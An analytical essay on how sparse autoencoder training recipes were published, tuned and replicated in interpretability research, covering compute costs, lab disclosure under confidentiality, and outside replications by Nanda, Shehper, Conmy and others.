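Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a newcomer has a recipe but no record of the search behind it, and repeats the search with five values of λ, four learning rates and three dictionary sizes. That takes 60 runs. Assume that each run uses 50 million activations and takes one GPU an hour, which is the rate in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, where a billion activations took 20 hours. Anthropic's 2023 SAEs trained on 8 billion activations, 160 times as many as each of these runs.

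| | 50 million activations per run | 8 billion activations per run |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 GPU-hour | 160 GPU-hours |
| All 60 runs | 60 GPU-hours | 9,600 GPU-hours |
| All 60 runs with three seeds each | 180 GPU-hours | 28,800 GPU-hours |
| Five runs, varying only λ | 5 GPU-hours | 800 GPU-hours |

The last row shows how many GPU-hours the newcomer might use if they could take the learning rate and dictionary size from a published history. They would save 55 GPU-hours on small runs and 8,800 on large ones, and every other group that starts from the same recipe could save as much.

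Newer hardware lowers these numbers. *Aligned Training* reports about 13 minutes for a run on 50 million tokens, which would bring the small search down to 13 GPU-hours. But the table leaves out evaluation and the hours someone spends reading features. *C$^{2}$R* needed about one GPU-hour to evaluate each SAE, so evaluating all 60 would take longer than training them at the faster rate.

The large search is a worst case, because a sensible researcher would tune on small runs and then train one large SAE. Whether this works depends on what the SAE is for. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 50 million activations reconstructed almost as well as ones trained on 500 million. But for one type of SAE, only 29% of the features had a match in the larger run under a strict similarity test, and only 2% did when the SAE was trained on 5 million activations. They kept the learning rate fixed,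 so they didn't test whether the best value for a small run is also best for a large one. A lab that has trained at both scales may already know, and this may be the most valuable part of its tuning history for a student with one GPU, who would otherwise have to guess.

### Is it too early, and who has the time?

Lan and colleagues accept that a flexible start suited a young field in which nobody yet knew what good practice was. They think the field now has enough experience to begin agreeing on standards, and that waiting would leave a larger and messier literature to organize. They answer the objection that techniques change too fast by arguing that general approaches outlast particular tools, as good programming habits do.

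That reply is weaker for SAEs, because researchers have replaced the sparsity rule several times. A standard that prescribed the λ penalty in 2023 would now be outdated, but a reporting rule would still apply, since a researcher can state the range searched for TopK as easily as for λ. Early checklists will still miss some details. Few people in 2023 would have thought to report how far the average activation lay from zero, which Simon and colleagues later showed can determine whether most features die. Shared code and logs can preserve some of what the checklists miss.

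The objection about time is more serious. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. That delay is a reason not to wait for reviewers, but a team can still attach a long methods section to a web page on the day it publishes.

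Some of the eight items also take much less work than others. A team that kept a log of its runs could probably turn it into a table of settings and scores in a day, and add a paragraph on how it chose the final settings. Ablations need new experiments. Removing eight parts of a recipe one at a time, at 160 GPU-hours a run, would take 1,280 GPU-hours before any retuning. It is reasonable to ask for the table from anyone who recommends a recipe, and to ask for the ablations only when a claim depends on them.

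A day is still a lot to ask for a minor note, and a strict rule might have kept some of the smaller points in *Circuits Updates* private. A bare table of logged runs could also mislead readers if the team changed its code between runs, because the runs would differ in ways the table doesn't show. A workable rule would depend on how authors expect readers to use the note. Someone reporting a curious observation could still do it in three paragraphs, but someone advising others on how to train SAEs would have to include the search.

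## How competition and confidentiality limit what labs disclose

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained very large SAEs on models they sell access to. Such companies may have more reasons than a university group to leave details out of a methods section. These reasons apply to some details more than others, so it helps to separate six: the model under study, its training data, the SAE's trained weights, the training code, the hyperparameters and the tuning history.

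### What three studies disclosed

Bricken and colleagues had little confidential information to protect in October 2023. They built their one-layer model for the study and trained it on the Pile, a public text dataset, instead of Anthropic's internal data, to make the experiments more reproducible. They reported the model's dimensions and the length of its training, and described the SAE method in detail, down to the four training steps at which they reset dead features. Readers could browse the dictionaries but couldn't download their weights or the training code. Nanda partly filled that gap by publishing two trained SAEs, a tutorial and a "(very!) rough" training codebase with his replication.

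They described some of their tuning in prose. For example, lower learning rates did better if training ran for long enough, and reducing the rate during training brought no further gain. They didn't list the rates in the text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. The paper omits the model's size, leaves the units off certain plots and uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) because Sonnet was "a proprietary model for both safety and competitive reasons". It describes the SAEs' training text as similar to parts of Anthropic's training data, without chat transcripts or images.

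*Scaling Monosemanticity* is more open about the SAEs themselves. It gives the three dictionary sizes (about 1, 4 and 34 million features) and a λ of 5, and reports that about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, an unfavorable result for the method. The team chose learning rates by trying a narrow range and keeping the value with the lowest loss, but the description of the runs doesn't state the range. The paper also includes a sentence on a failed variant, a penalty based on the tanh function, which improved the proxy measurements but made the features less interpretable "for unknown reasons".

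Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, studied GPT-2 small, which anyone can download, and GPT-4, which OpenAI keeps closed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced this research, lists a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, code for using them, and a viewer for features from both models, but not the GPT-4 SAEs. OpenAI's code repository also contains training code.

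Gao and colleagues disclosed less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2 small, even in small details such as which layer they used. They specified layer 8 for GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 they said only that the layer was five-sixths of the way through the network. They still reported that the largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million features, was trained on 40 billion tokens, and ended with 7% of its features dead.

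They also published the fullest tuning record of the three studies. For the standard SAE with a λ penalty on GPT-2, they list four learning rates, five values of λ and two intervals for resetting dead features, or 40 combinations if they ran them all. They give similar ranges for two other existing methods. For GPT-4, they report similar sweeps and name the main differences, though they had less confidence in some of those runs. They found that the highest workable learning rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary halves that rate.

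| | One-layer model (October 2023) | Claude 3 Sonnet (May 2024) | GPT-2 small (June 2024) | GPT-4 (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied model | Full description, no weights | Name and version, no size or weights | Public weights | No weights |
| Its training data | The Pile, a public dataset | Internal | Not in the release | Not in the release |
| SAE weights | Feature browser only | Feature browser only | Full set | Feature viewer only |
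| Training code | Equations and written steps | Equations, with more detail in the April 2024 update | Public | Public code, plus a description of the large-scale system |
| Hyperparameters | Most | Dictionary sizes and λ, with typical values for others in the April update | Most | Many, some as trends |
| Tuning history | Partial, in prose | How the team chose some settings, and one failed variant | Ranges for three existing methods, and ablations | Differences from the GPT-2 sweeps |

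### What an SAE can reveal about its model

A company that sells access to a model gives away its product if it publishes the model's weights. It may also want to protect the model's training data, but it can train the SAE on other text. Templeton and colleagues took the text examples in their article from two public datasets, the Pile and Common Crawl, so they had already run Sonnet on public text.

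One reason to withhold an SAE's weights is that they reveal the width of the model it was trained on, which is a strong clue to the model's size. The decoder has one row for each number in the model's activation vector, so anyone with the weights could count the rows. Outsiders lose little when a lab withholds these weights, because an SAE is of limited use without its own model's activations. Google DeepMind avoided this problem with Gemma Scope by training the SAEs on models whose weights were already public.

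Some ordinary training statistics also reveal the width. In a simple implementation, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train an SAE is roughly

$$C \approx 12\,D\,F\,T$$

An SAE's encoder and decoder each use about 2DF operations per token, where D is the width and F is the number of features. Training takes about three times as many operations as running the SAE once, so training on T tokens takes about 12DFT operations. If a lab reports that an SAE with a million features took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train on a billion tokens, a reader can work out that D is about 10,000.

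Publishing the reconstruction error can also reveal a model's width. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equaled the width, D. If an SAE failed to explain a third of the variation, its squared error would be roughly D/3, and a reader who knew the error and the unexplained fraction could work out D.

A lab can avoid these leaks and still publish a tuning history. For each run, it could list the λ, learning rate, dictionary size, number of steps and share of dead features, and give errors as percentages, as Templeton and colleagues did for their final SAEs. It could also publish searches on small models that it doesn't sell. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* includes results for nine such runs, covering three values of λ on models with one or four layers.

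Training code is harder to release safely. The Sonnet team's code split SAEs across many processors, shuffled huge sets of activations and managed jobs that depended on one another. Code like this may rely on a company's internal systems, so the lab would have to separate it from those systems before publishing it. OpenAI's repository suggests this is possible, at least for code that trains SAEs on a small public model.

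### Whether interpretability speeds up AI

Some alignment researchers worry instead that learning how models work will help people build more powerful ones sooner. They debated this on LessWrong in 2023, before Anthropic's October article. The two researchers who started the discussion thought there was no general answer to whether such work should be published. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely, and showing work to a few trusted people first if it had a high potential to improve capabilities.

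With two exceptions, they thought interpreting particular networks had contributed very little to capabilities. But this might only mean that interpretability wasn't very good yet, since tools more useful for safety would probably also make models easier to improve. They also expected a few publishing decisions to account for most of the risk, so five harmless minor papers wouldn't show that a major one was safe. They thought a sparse coding scheme, such as an SAE, was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers.

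Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding whether to publish it. He wrote that a better understanding of superposition was well worth the side effects on capabilities. Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Casper also pointed out that many interpretability tools make models perform worse, which is a reason to publish them.

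Bushnaq was more worried about what would happen if the field succeeded. Bushnaq thought that alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this much insight could also massively improve capabilities. Bushnaq suggested that research groups start using confidentiality agreements, even if these relied only on honor. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, wanted a large interpretability community that shared its findings freely among members but not with the rest of the world.

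The commenters were just as divided. One argued that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities because so few people work on interpretability. Another thought that publishing the early Transformer Circuits work had probably done harm, because it helped inspire attempts at new architectures such as Hyena. A third quoted an argument that tools improve when thousands of people use and modify them, as cars and programming libraries did. On this view, speeding up capabilities by six months would be worthwhile if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

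Most of this debate is about insights into language models, and an SAE's tuning history contains few of those. Knowing that a certain learning rate killed most of an SAE's features would not help a competitor build a better chatbot. The engineering behind very large SAEs could have wider uses, but Gao and colleagues disclosed theirs. In an appendix, they explain how to skip calculations for inactive features, which could in theory make training up to six times more efficient, and how they split their largest SAE 512 ways.

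The worry is more reasonable when interpretability researchers help design the language models. In April 2024, Anthropic announced a small working group to look for architectures that are easier to interpret. The group belonged to both the interpretability team and the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training. Its findings could end up in Anthropic's products, so the company would have a stronger reason to keep them private.

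### Competition and publication policy

Labs may also hold back work because rivals could use it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. A current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

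Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) presents this as a move from open research toward commercial products. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. The company replied, according to the technology blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that deciding early what researchers could publish prevented wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Two months before the Financial Times report, Google (2025) had said, only in general terms, that it remained committed to sharing what it learned.

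It isn't clear that an SAE paper would count as "strategic", and Google DeepMind's interpretability team was still posting publicly in December 2025. But even a six-month delay would matter for training advice. Anthropic published a recipe in October 2023 and replaced it the following April, so a six-month embargo would have delayed the first recipe until about the time the team stopped using it. A demanding approval process would also discourage short notes more than long papers, because a note is less likely to be worth the effort of getting it approved.

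In the 2023 debate, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company improve its models. Another doubted that managers set research directions this way and expected hiring and company culture to have more influence. Neither offered direct evidence.

There is better evidence that the labs didn't treat SAE recipes as trade secrets. By early June 2024, Gao and colleagues had used two changes from Anthropic's April recipe in their comparison runs on GPT-4. They thanked Anthropic's Trenton Bricken for feedback on a draft, which OpenAI probably wouldn't have shown to a competitor if it wanted to keep its SAE methods secret. They also thanked Olah, Templeton and Nanda, among others, for discussions. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's team had thanked four researchers who had worked on OpenAI's 2023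 paper about explaining neurons.

### Why tuning histories are still missing

Confidentiality explains the missing weights and training data of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 much better than it explains the missing tuning histories. If it were the main reason for those omissions too, the one-layer study would probably have included a full tuning history, because the model was tiny, had no customers and was trained on public text. Yet Bricken and colleagues gave only a partial account in prose, as did Templeton and colleagues, who studied a commercial model.

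A simpler explanation is that writing up failed runs takes time and benefits researchers little. The OpenAI paper fits this explanation, because it is most specific about tuning where the detail supports its claim to have a better method. Gao and colleagues gave detailed search ranges for the older methods they wanted to beat, which a skeptical reader might suspect them of not tuning properly. For their own TopK method, they mostly summarized what they had learned.

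Anthropic's team probably had much of the data needed for a tuning history. In 2023, its software automatically plotted comparisons between the experiments in a scan. By May 2024, the team regularly trained a standard set of SAEs to compare with new experiments and had a web page for tracking jobs. Exporting the settings and scores might have been quick, but for a commercial model someone would also have had to check every column for clues to the model's size. Confidentiality can therefore add work to publishing a tuning history even when it doesn't forbid publication.

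Confidentiality may also have limited disclosure more than the documents show. Templeton and colleagues gave the model's size, the plot units and the tokenizer as examples of what they had withheld or changed, so they may have omitted other details for the same reason.

The field was also small enough for many people to get answers by asking. Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024. Their team had 17 people, so about a third of those working full-time in the field could ask a coworker how Anthropic had tuned its SAEs. Some outsiders also got help directly. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) said advice from Anthropic and other researchers had made it possible to train SAEs faster than before.

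Bloom did that work in a training program with two experienced mentors. A written history would have been more useful to a student without such contacts, but the estimate of 50 positions excludes most students.

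## Could outsiders rebuild the method from the October 2023 article?

*Towards Monosemanticity* has a public appendix, much of which is advice on training SAEs. Over the following months, several people outside Anthropic trained their own SAEs. Their notes describe which parts of the recipe were easy to reproduce and which they had to work out for themselves.

### The published recipe

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile. They kept the activations for 250 tokens from each passage, for a total of 10 billion vectors, and shuffled them so every training batch mixed many passages. Training took one million steps of 8,192 vectors each, or about 8.2 billion vectors in all. At two bytes per number, 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers fill about 10 terabytes, so many students would have struggled just to store the data.

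The encoder and decoder have separate weights, and every decoder vector has length one. The encoder subtracts an offset $b_d$, called the pre-encoder bias, from its input. This offset starts at the geometric median of the data, a kind of center that extreme values barely move. Without the subtraction, the team's SAEs failed a check on toy problems.

The most elaborate part is resampling, which gives dead features a fresh start. It happens at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

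1. Find every feature that hasn't fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Measure the SAE's current loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead feature, pick one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length one and make it the feature's new decoder vector.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its encoder offset to zero.
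6. Clear the optimizer's running averages for the weights that changed.

Because of the squaring, an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to seed a new feature. The short encoder weights make the new feature fire only weakly at first, and only on similar inputs, so it doesn't disrupt the rest of the SAE much. Bricken and colleagues warn that resampling still causes sudden jumps in the loss and that resampling too often makes training diverge. They also list conditions that affect how many features die: a high learning rate, small batches, repeated data, too many tokens from one passage, and too many steps.

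### What the recipe leaves out

A programmer could implement all of this from the description, but wouldn't know how much each part matters without rigorous ablations. Bricken and colleagues say that their resampling procedure beat the simpler method of giving dead features new random weights. They don't say by how much, so a reader can't tell whether the simpler method would waste 1% of the dictionary or half of it.

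Bricken and colleagues link to a table with the dictionary size and λ of each run. In the text, they don't say what learning rate they settled on, how many runs they tried, or why they chose one λ over another. Their only hint of how long the search took is a remark in the contributions statement about the two lead authors' effort.

### A factor of 512

Even the λ values in the table are easy to misuse. The formula in the appendix shows the squared error as a sum over the 512 elements of each vector, and only a note below it explains that the team used the average. For one vector, the loss was therefore

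$$\frac{1}{512}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Multiplying the whole expression by 512 turns the first term into the printed one and the penalty's coefficient into 512λ, without changing which weights minimize the expression. Someone using the printed formula would therefore need λ = 1.536 to match λ = 0.003 in the averaged version. If they copied 0.003, their penalty would be 512 times too weak.

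In a simplified case with one feature, suppose the feature's direction is present in an input with strength $a$, and the SAE gives the feature the value $f$. With the averaged error, the loss is $(a-f)^2/512 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - 256\lambda$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $256\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.003$, the feature is off unless its strength is above 0.77. With the printed formula, the loss is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, and the cutoff is 0.0015. A feature with strength 0.1 would therefore be off in the original setup and on in the copy. Real features overlap, so the exact cutoffs would differ, but the copy would probably reconstruct its inputs very well with far too many features active.

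The opposite mistake is to use a λ tuned for a summed error with an averaged error. The penalty is then 512 times too strong, and most features die. Neel Nanda's first few SAEs failed because λ was too high and almost all their features died, though he doesn't say whether this mistake was the reason.

Shehper, who rebuilt the method in the code repository *sparse-dictionary-learning*, probably ran into a scaling problem of this kind too. Shehper first got the best results with λ = 0.0000003, far below Anthropic's values, and wrote, "I do not know why this is the case." For a later run, Shehper chose λ = 0.001. The later code averages the penalty over the vectors in a batch. If the earlier code summed it over the batch of 8,192 vectors instead, the earlier λ was equivalent to 0.0000003 × 8,192, or about 0.0025, which is close to the later value.

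The same kind of confusion had affected earlier research. In Sharkey's 2022 report, larger dictionaries seemed to need a larger λ, which showed up as diagonal lines in the plots. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* traced the lines to code that divided λ by the dictionary size. Without the division, the same λ worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes.

A few lines of the original code would have resolved the ambiguity behind these mistakes. A tuning history wouldn't have, because a list of rejected λ values is just as ambiguous as one recommended value. Anthropic's team later reduced the problem in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* by rescaling the activations so that the same λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes. Published formulas could still be wrong, though. A later note in *Circuits Updates* corrects the range of the starting weights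 from 1/n to 1/√n, a difference of a factor of about 23 for n = 512.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, tested the method on gelu-1l, a public one-layer model that Anthropic hadn't trained. The model used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, and was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. The layer he studied had 2,048 neurons, compared with 512 in Anthropic's. His SAE had 16,384 features, eight per neuron, the same ratio as in Anthropic's main run. He trained it on 2 billion tokens with λ = 0.003, which took about 12 hours on one GPU.

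The main result held up when Nanda tested it. Six of the first eight features examined outside the ultra-low-density cluster seemed interpretable, including one for headlines and another for phrases like "and I". Because the sample is so small, that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Nanda also checked whether the features simply corresponded to individual neurons. About 92% drew on many neurons, 4% mostly on a single neuron, and 4% on between two and ten.

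The SAE's reconstruction of the activations preserved 92% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, measured against deleting the activations. Deletion is a weak baseline, since replacing every activation with its average already recovers 25%. Measured against that average, the SAE recovered about 89% of the remaining contribution.

But Nanda's SAE wasted far more of its dictionary than Anthropic's did. About 60% of its features were in the ultra-low-density cluster and none were dead, while in Anthropic's main run 7% were in the cluster and 4% were dead. Removing the cluster lowered Nanda's 92% only to 91%, so most of his dictionary was contributing almost nothing. That left about 6,550 ordinary features. At Anthropic's rate of waste, a dictionary of about 7,400 features, less than half the size of his, would have supplied as many.

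Nanda suspected his resampling. He had taken what he called "the lazy route" of giving rarely active features new random weights, the method that Bricken and colleagues had already reported as worse. This is a plausible explanation, but his setup differed from theirs in several other ways:

- He used a quarter as much data, and a different model.
- He reset features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare features drifted above that limit, and the rule stopped catching them.
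- His decoder vectors didn't keep a length of one, because of a bug.

Someone following the published description could easily introduce this bug. Bricken and colleagues first reset every decoder vector to length one after each training step, then found it better to "instead" remove the part of the gradient that would lengthen or shorten the vector. A reader could conclude that the second method replaces the first. Nanda removed that part of the gradient but didn't reset the lengths. Even a step at a right angle to a vector makes it slightly longer, and a step of length ε turns a length of 1 into √(1 + ε²). If every step had a length of 0.001, the roughly 490,000 steps in his run would stretch the vector to about 1.22. Shehper's code removes that part of the gradient at every step and also resets the lengths every 1,000 steps.

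Nanda also got different results when he used the same parameters to train SAEs on a two-layer model. Those SAEs had few ultra-low-density features, and most had truly dead features. He had also switched from the layer's internal activations to its output, so he couldn't say which change was responsible. Resampling is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

### Why the rare features looked alike

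Strangely, almost all of Nanda's rare features had encoder weights that pointed in nearly the same direction. He compared each feature's encoder weights with the average for the rare features, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was above 0.95 for 97.5% of them. A single input activated 95% of them. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions.

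A second SAE with a different random seed produced almost the same encoder direction, with a similarity of 0.96. This led Nanda to suspect that the direction was a real property of the language model. He looked at the texts that activated it, the neurons it used and the words it made more likely, but couldn't interpret it. He then trained another SAE that couldn't use the direction, and its rare features clustered around a different direction.

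A commenter on the post proposed that these features were dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less often, and many features get stuck firing very rarely. The best way to keep a useless feature from firing is to point it in a direction where almost none of the data activates it. All the dying features are trained on the same data, so they converge on the same direction. There may be several such directions, which would explain why blocking one produced another. Because the direction only serves to avoid firing, the few texts that do activate the feature needn't have anything in common.

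Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024) reached a similar conclusion in the February *Circuits Updates* and identified the direction. In their account, the rare features have almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary features have similar weight on these neurons but also have weight on others.

Their explanation depends on the pre-encoder bias. A weakly active neuron has nearly the same value on every input, and after the encoder subtracts $b_d$, a nonzero constant remains. If that constant is 0.2, a feature with a weight of −3 on the neuron gets −0.6 on every input, which has the same effect as lowering its offset by 0.6. Whenever training pushes a useless feature to fire less, it lowers the offset and makes these weights more negative. Meanwhile, the weights on other neurons shrink toward zero, so the weakly active neurons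 determine the feature's direction. These neurons are the same for every feature and every random seed.

Templeton and colleagues' account also explains why Nanda's runs with different seeds found the same direction, without assuming that the direction represents anything in the language model. Simon and colleagues later analyzed a related effect, in which a constant part of the activations determines before training starts which features are live. Neither the commenter nor Anthropic explained the upward drift that Nanda saw late in training. The commenter had predicted that the rare features would instead keep getting rarer if left alone.

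Anthropic's team concluded that the cluster was an ordinary case of the λ penalty killing features before they reach a useful direction, which it called "a constant struggle" in training SAEs. It wrote that most features in its own very wide SAEs had ended up in the cluster, and it hadn't found the cause either when it published the article. Nanda's 60% was therefore not simply the result of an outsider failing to follow instructions.

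### Other rebuilds

Shehper's rebuild is the closest to the original. Shehper used a new one-layer model with the same dimensions as Anthropic's, trained on a different public dataset, and followed the resampling procedure almost line by line. About 7% of the features were dead and another 5% were ultra-low-density, a total of 12% compared with Anthropic's 11%. Shehper found features including ones for French, German, Japanese, sports leagues and calendar dates. Arthur Conmy worked with the same model as Nanda and tried to find out which parts of the method mattered most.

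| | Anthropic's main run | Nanda | Conmy | Shehper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Features | 4,096 | 16,384 | About 131,000 in the main tests | 4,096 |
| Activations used | 8 billion | 2 billion | About 245 million in most runs | 4 billion |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| λ | Listed in a linked table | 0.003 | 0.008 to 0.016 | 0.001 |
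| New weights for dead features | Based on poorly reconstructed inputs | Random | Close to Anthropic's method | Anthropic's method |
| Dead features | 4% | None | No figure | 7% |
| Ultra-low-density features | 7% | 60% | No figure | 5% |

Shehper still had to choose λ and the learning rate with a grid search. The work also required about three days on a GPU to train the language model and 770 gigabytes to store an early version of the activation dataset, which had only 800 million vectors.

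In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Conmy (2023) ranked dictionary size as the most important trick and resampling as the second. On several of the largest SAEs, replacing a version of Anthropic's resampling with random weights left slightly fewer features active per token but preserved much less of the model's performance. Anthropic had already made this comparison, and Conmy reran it and published the size of the difference.

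The third item on the list was a step missing from Anthropic's recipe. Conmy cut the learning rate to a tenth at the start of training and after every resampling, then raised it back to normal over 1,000 training steps. Samuel Marks had added the same procedure at about the same time. Conmy also used a learning rate of 0.0012 and averaged the squared error over the elements, describing the averaging as a guess at what would scale better. Bricken and colleagues had also averaged the error and explained this choice in the note below their formula.

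Conmy's last result contradicted the article. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled their data carefully, and they had personally advised Nanda to keep tokens from the same prompt out of the same batch. Nanda lacked the space to store and shuffle everything, so he shuffled a smaller buffer and kept refilling it. When Conmy stopped shuffling the buffer, three SAEs did better than the best shuffled ones. Conmy was surprised and didn't recommend giving up shuffling. The runs were short and documents still arrived in random order, so the result is weak evidence against Anthropic's advice. But nobody outside Anthropic could compare it with the experiments behind that advice.

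In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks (2023) released SAEs trained with Aaron Mueller on each layer of a six-layer model. In one set with 32,768 features per layer, only 12% to 23% of the features were alive, though the SAEs preserved 72% to 95% of each layer's contribution. Marks judged them "decent, but not amazing" and good enough to begin the project they were made for. Like Nanda, Marks and Mueller got usable features even though most of the features in the dictionary were dead.

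### A different recipe with a similar result

Cunningham and colleagues had found interpretable features with a recipe that differed from Anthropic's in many details. Robert Huben (2023), in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, set out the differences between the two teams' methods as a coauthor of that earlier preprint. Anthropic had studied the activations inside one layer of a model it built itself. Huben's team had studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in two public models. It used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, and gave the decoder no offset:

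$$\hat{x} = W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

Anthropic's version has separate weights and an offset $c$:

$$\hat{x} = V^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) + c$$

Huben's version of Anthropic's formula omits the separate pre-encoder bias, which is unnecessary because the encoder's offset can absorb the subtraction: $W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$. The pre-encoder bias therefore doesn't expand what an SAE can represent. It can only affect where training starts and how it proceeds, so a reader who copies the architecture but not the starting values could lose most of the benefit.

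The teams disagreed about whether the encoder and decoder should share weights. Bricken and colleagues argued that the two need different directions, because the encoder must detect a feature while ignoring similar ones and the decoder must represent it accurately. In Nanda's SAE, the encoder and decoder weights for ordinary features had a median similarity of only 0.5, which supports that argument. But Huben's team got interpretable features with shared weights, so separate weights can't be essential to the basic result.

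Huben saw the two projects as a form of replication, but noted that Anthropic hadn't checked the comparison. The projects weren't fully independent, since both followed Sharkey's report. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* adds that Trenton Bricken had also replicated the report's toy results. Even so, getting interpretable features didn't require Anthropic's exact recipe, since SAEs produced them with shared and separate weights, in different parts of several models, and with amounts of data that differed more than 100-fold.

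### How good the copies were

The rebuilders mostly judged their SAEs by reconstruction, the number of features active at once, and a reading of some of the features. These tests can't show whether a copy has learned a stable set of features. Conmy argued that stopping at 245 million tokens probably didn't change the conclusions, because the scores had mostly leveled off. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In SAEs trained on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the agreement between SAEs with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to a similarity of 0.73, about 2.4 times the level for random dictionaries.

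Liu found a similar gap in larger language models. Repeated passes over a small dataset aren't the same as fresh text, so the numbers don't apply directly to Conmy's runs. But Bricken and colleagues had also found that more data made features subjectively "sharper", and someone rebuilding the method who stopped training when the reconstruction score leveled off could have missed that improvement.

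Newcomers also didn't know how good the features were supposed to be. Tom Angsten began a replication with high expectations, and when a feature made no sense, Angsten blamed poor hyperparameters, a bug in the code or a possible shortcoming in the method. These causes call for different responses, and the article's best examples didn't help Angsten tell which one applied. Saved weights from an ordinary run, with code to score them, would have let newcomers test their own measurements first.

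### What more disclosure would have saved

Defenders of informal publication can point to Shehper, who got close to Anthropic's share of wasted features using a written procedure and a search over two settings. They can also point to the cluster of rare features that Nanda published but couldn't explain. A commenter suggested a cause, and Anthropic's team followed up within months in a note that might never have become a paper.

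Critics can point to the work that outsiders repeated. Anthropic had already compared its resampling with random weights, so including one number from that comparison in the appendix might have persuaded Nanda not to take the shortcut and saved Conmy from running the test. Publishing the learning rate and a short table of values that failed would have narrowed Shehper's search. A commenter thanked Conmy for combining advice, detailed results and code, and called this "something like 10x more useful" than the usual way of sharing such insights.

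Even a full tuning history would have left some problems unsolved. Code would have helped more with the scaling of λ and the length of the decoder vectors, and Anthropic itself hadn't solved the problem of rare features. The recipe also turned out to be replaceable. By November 2025, *Training SAEs*, Stevens's page of practical tips, named OpenAI's 2024 paper and Google's Gemma Scope as the best references.

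## Did frequent revisions save outsiders work or cost them work?

Anthropic's team kept changing its October 2023 method while outsiders were still rebuilding it. Anyone who promptly followed the team's January 2024 advice would have implemented a technique that the team dropped two months later. How much work this wasted depends on what they did with the technique before then.

### From January to April 2024

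In the January *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Templeton recommended replacing resampling with ghost grads, an extra term in the training loss. The term runs the dead features on their own, with an exponential function in place of ReLU so that they receive a gradient, and trains them to match whatever the live features failed to reconstruct. Jermyn and Templeton wrote that this worked "significantly better" than resampling and often left no dead features. It also roughly doubled the computing needed for training. They thought the extra computing was often worthwhile, because more than half of the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. At that death rate, an SAE half the size trained with ghost grads has as many live features as the full-size SAE trained with resampling, and needs about the same amount of computing.

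In February, Tom Conerly reported that a bug in the team's code had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but had made little difference in first experiments on larger ones, and that the team didn't understand well when or why they helped. The same update included other recommendations, such as setting beta1 to zero. Beta1 is a setting in Adam, the standard optimizer, that controls how much each training step depends on earlier gradients.

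In March, the team withdrew its advice on ghost grads, beta1 and a pruning step, because the three no longer helped after it had fixed bugs and made other changes. This time it put checking ahead of speed, saying it would publish the other changes "once we've vetted them further". As a result, until the April update, readers knew that some of the advice was out of date but not what had replaced it.

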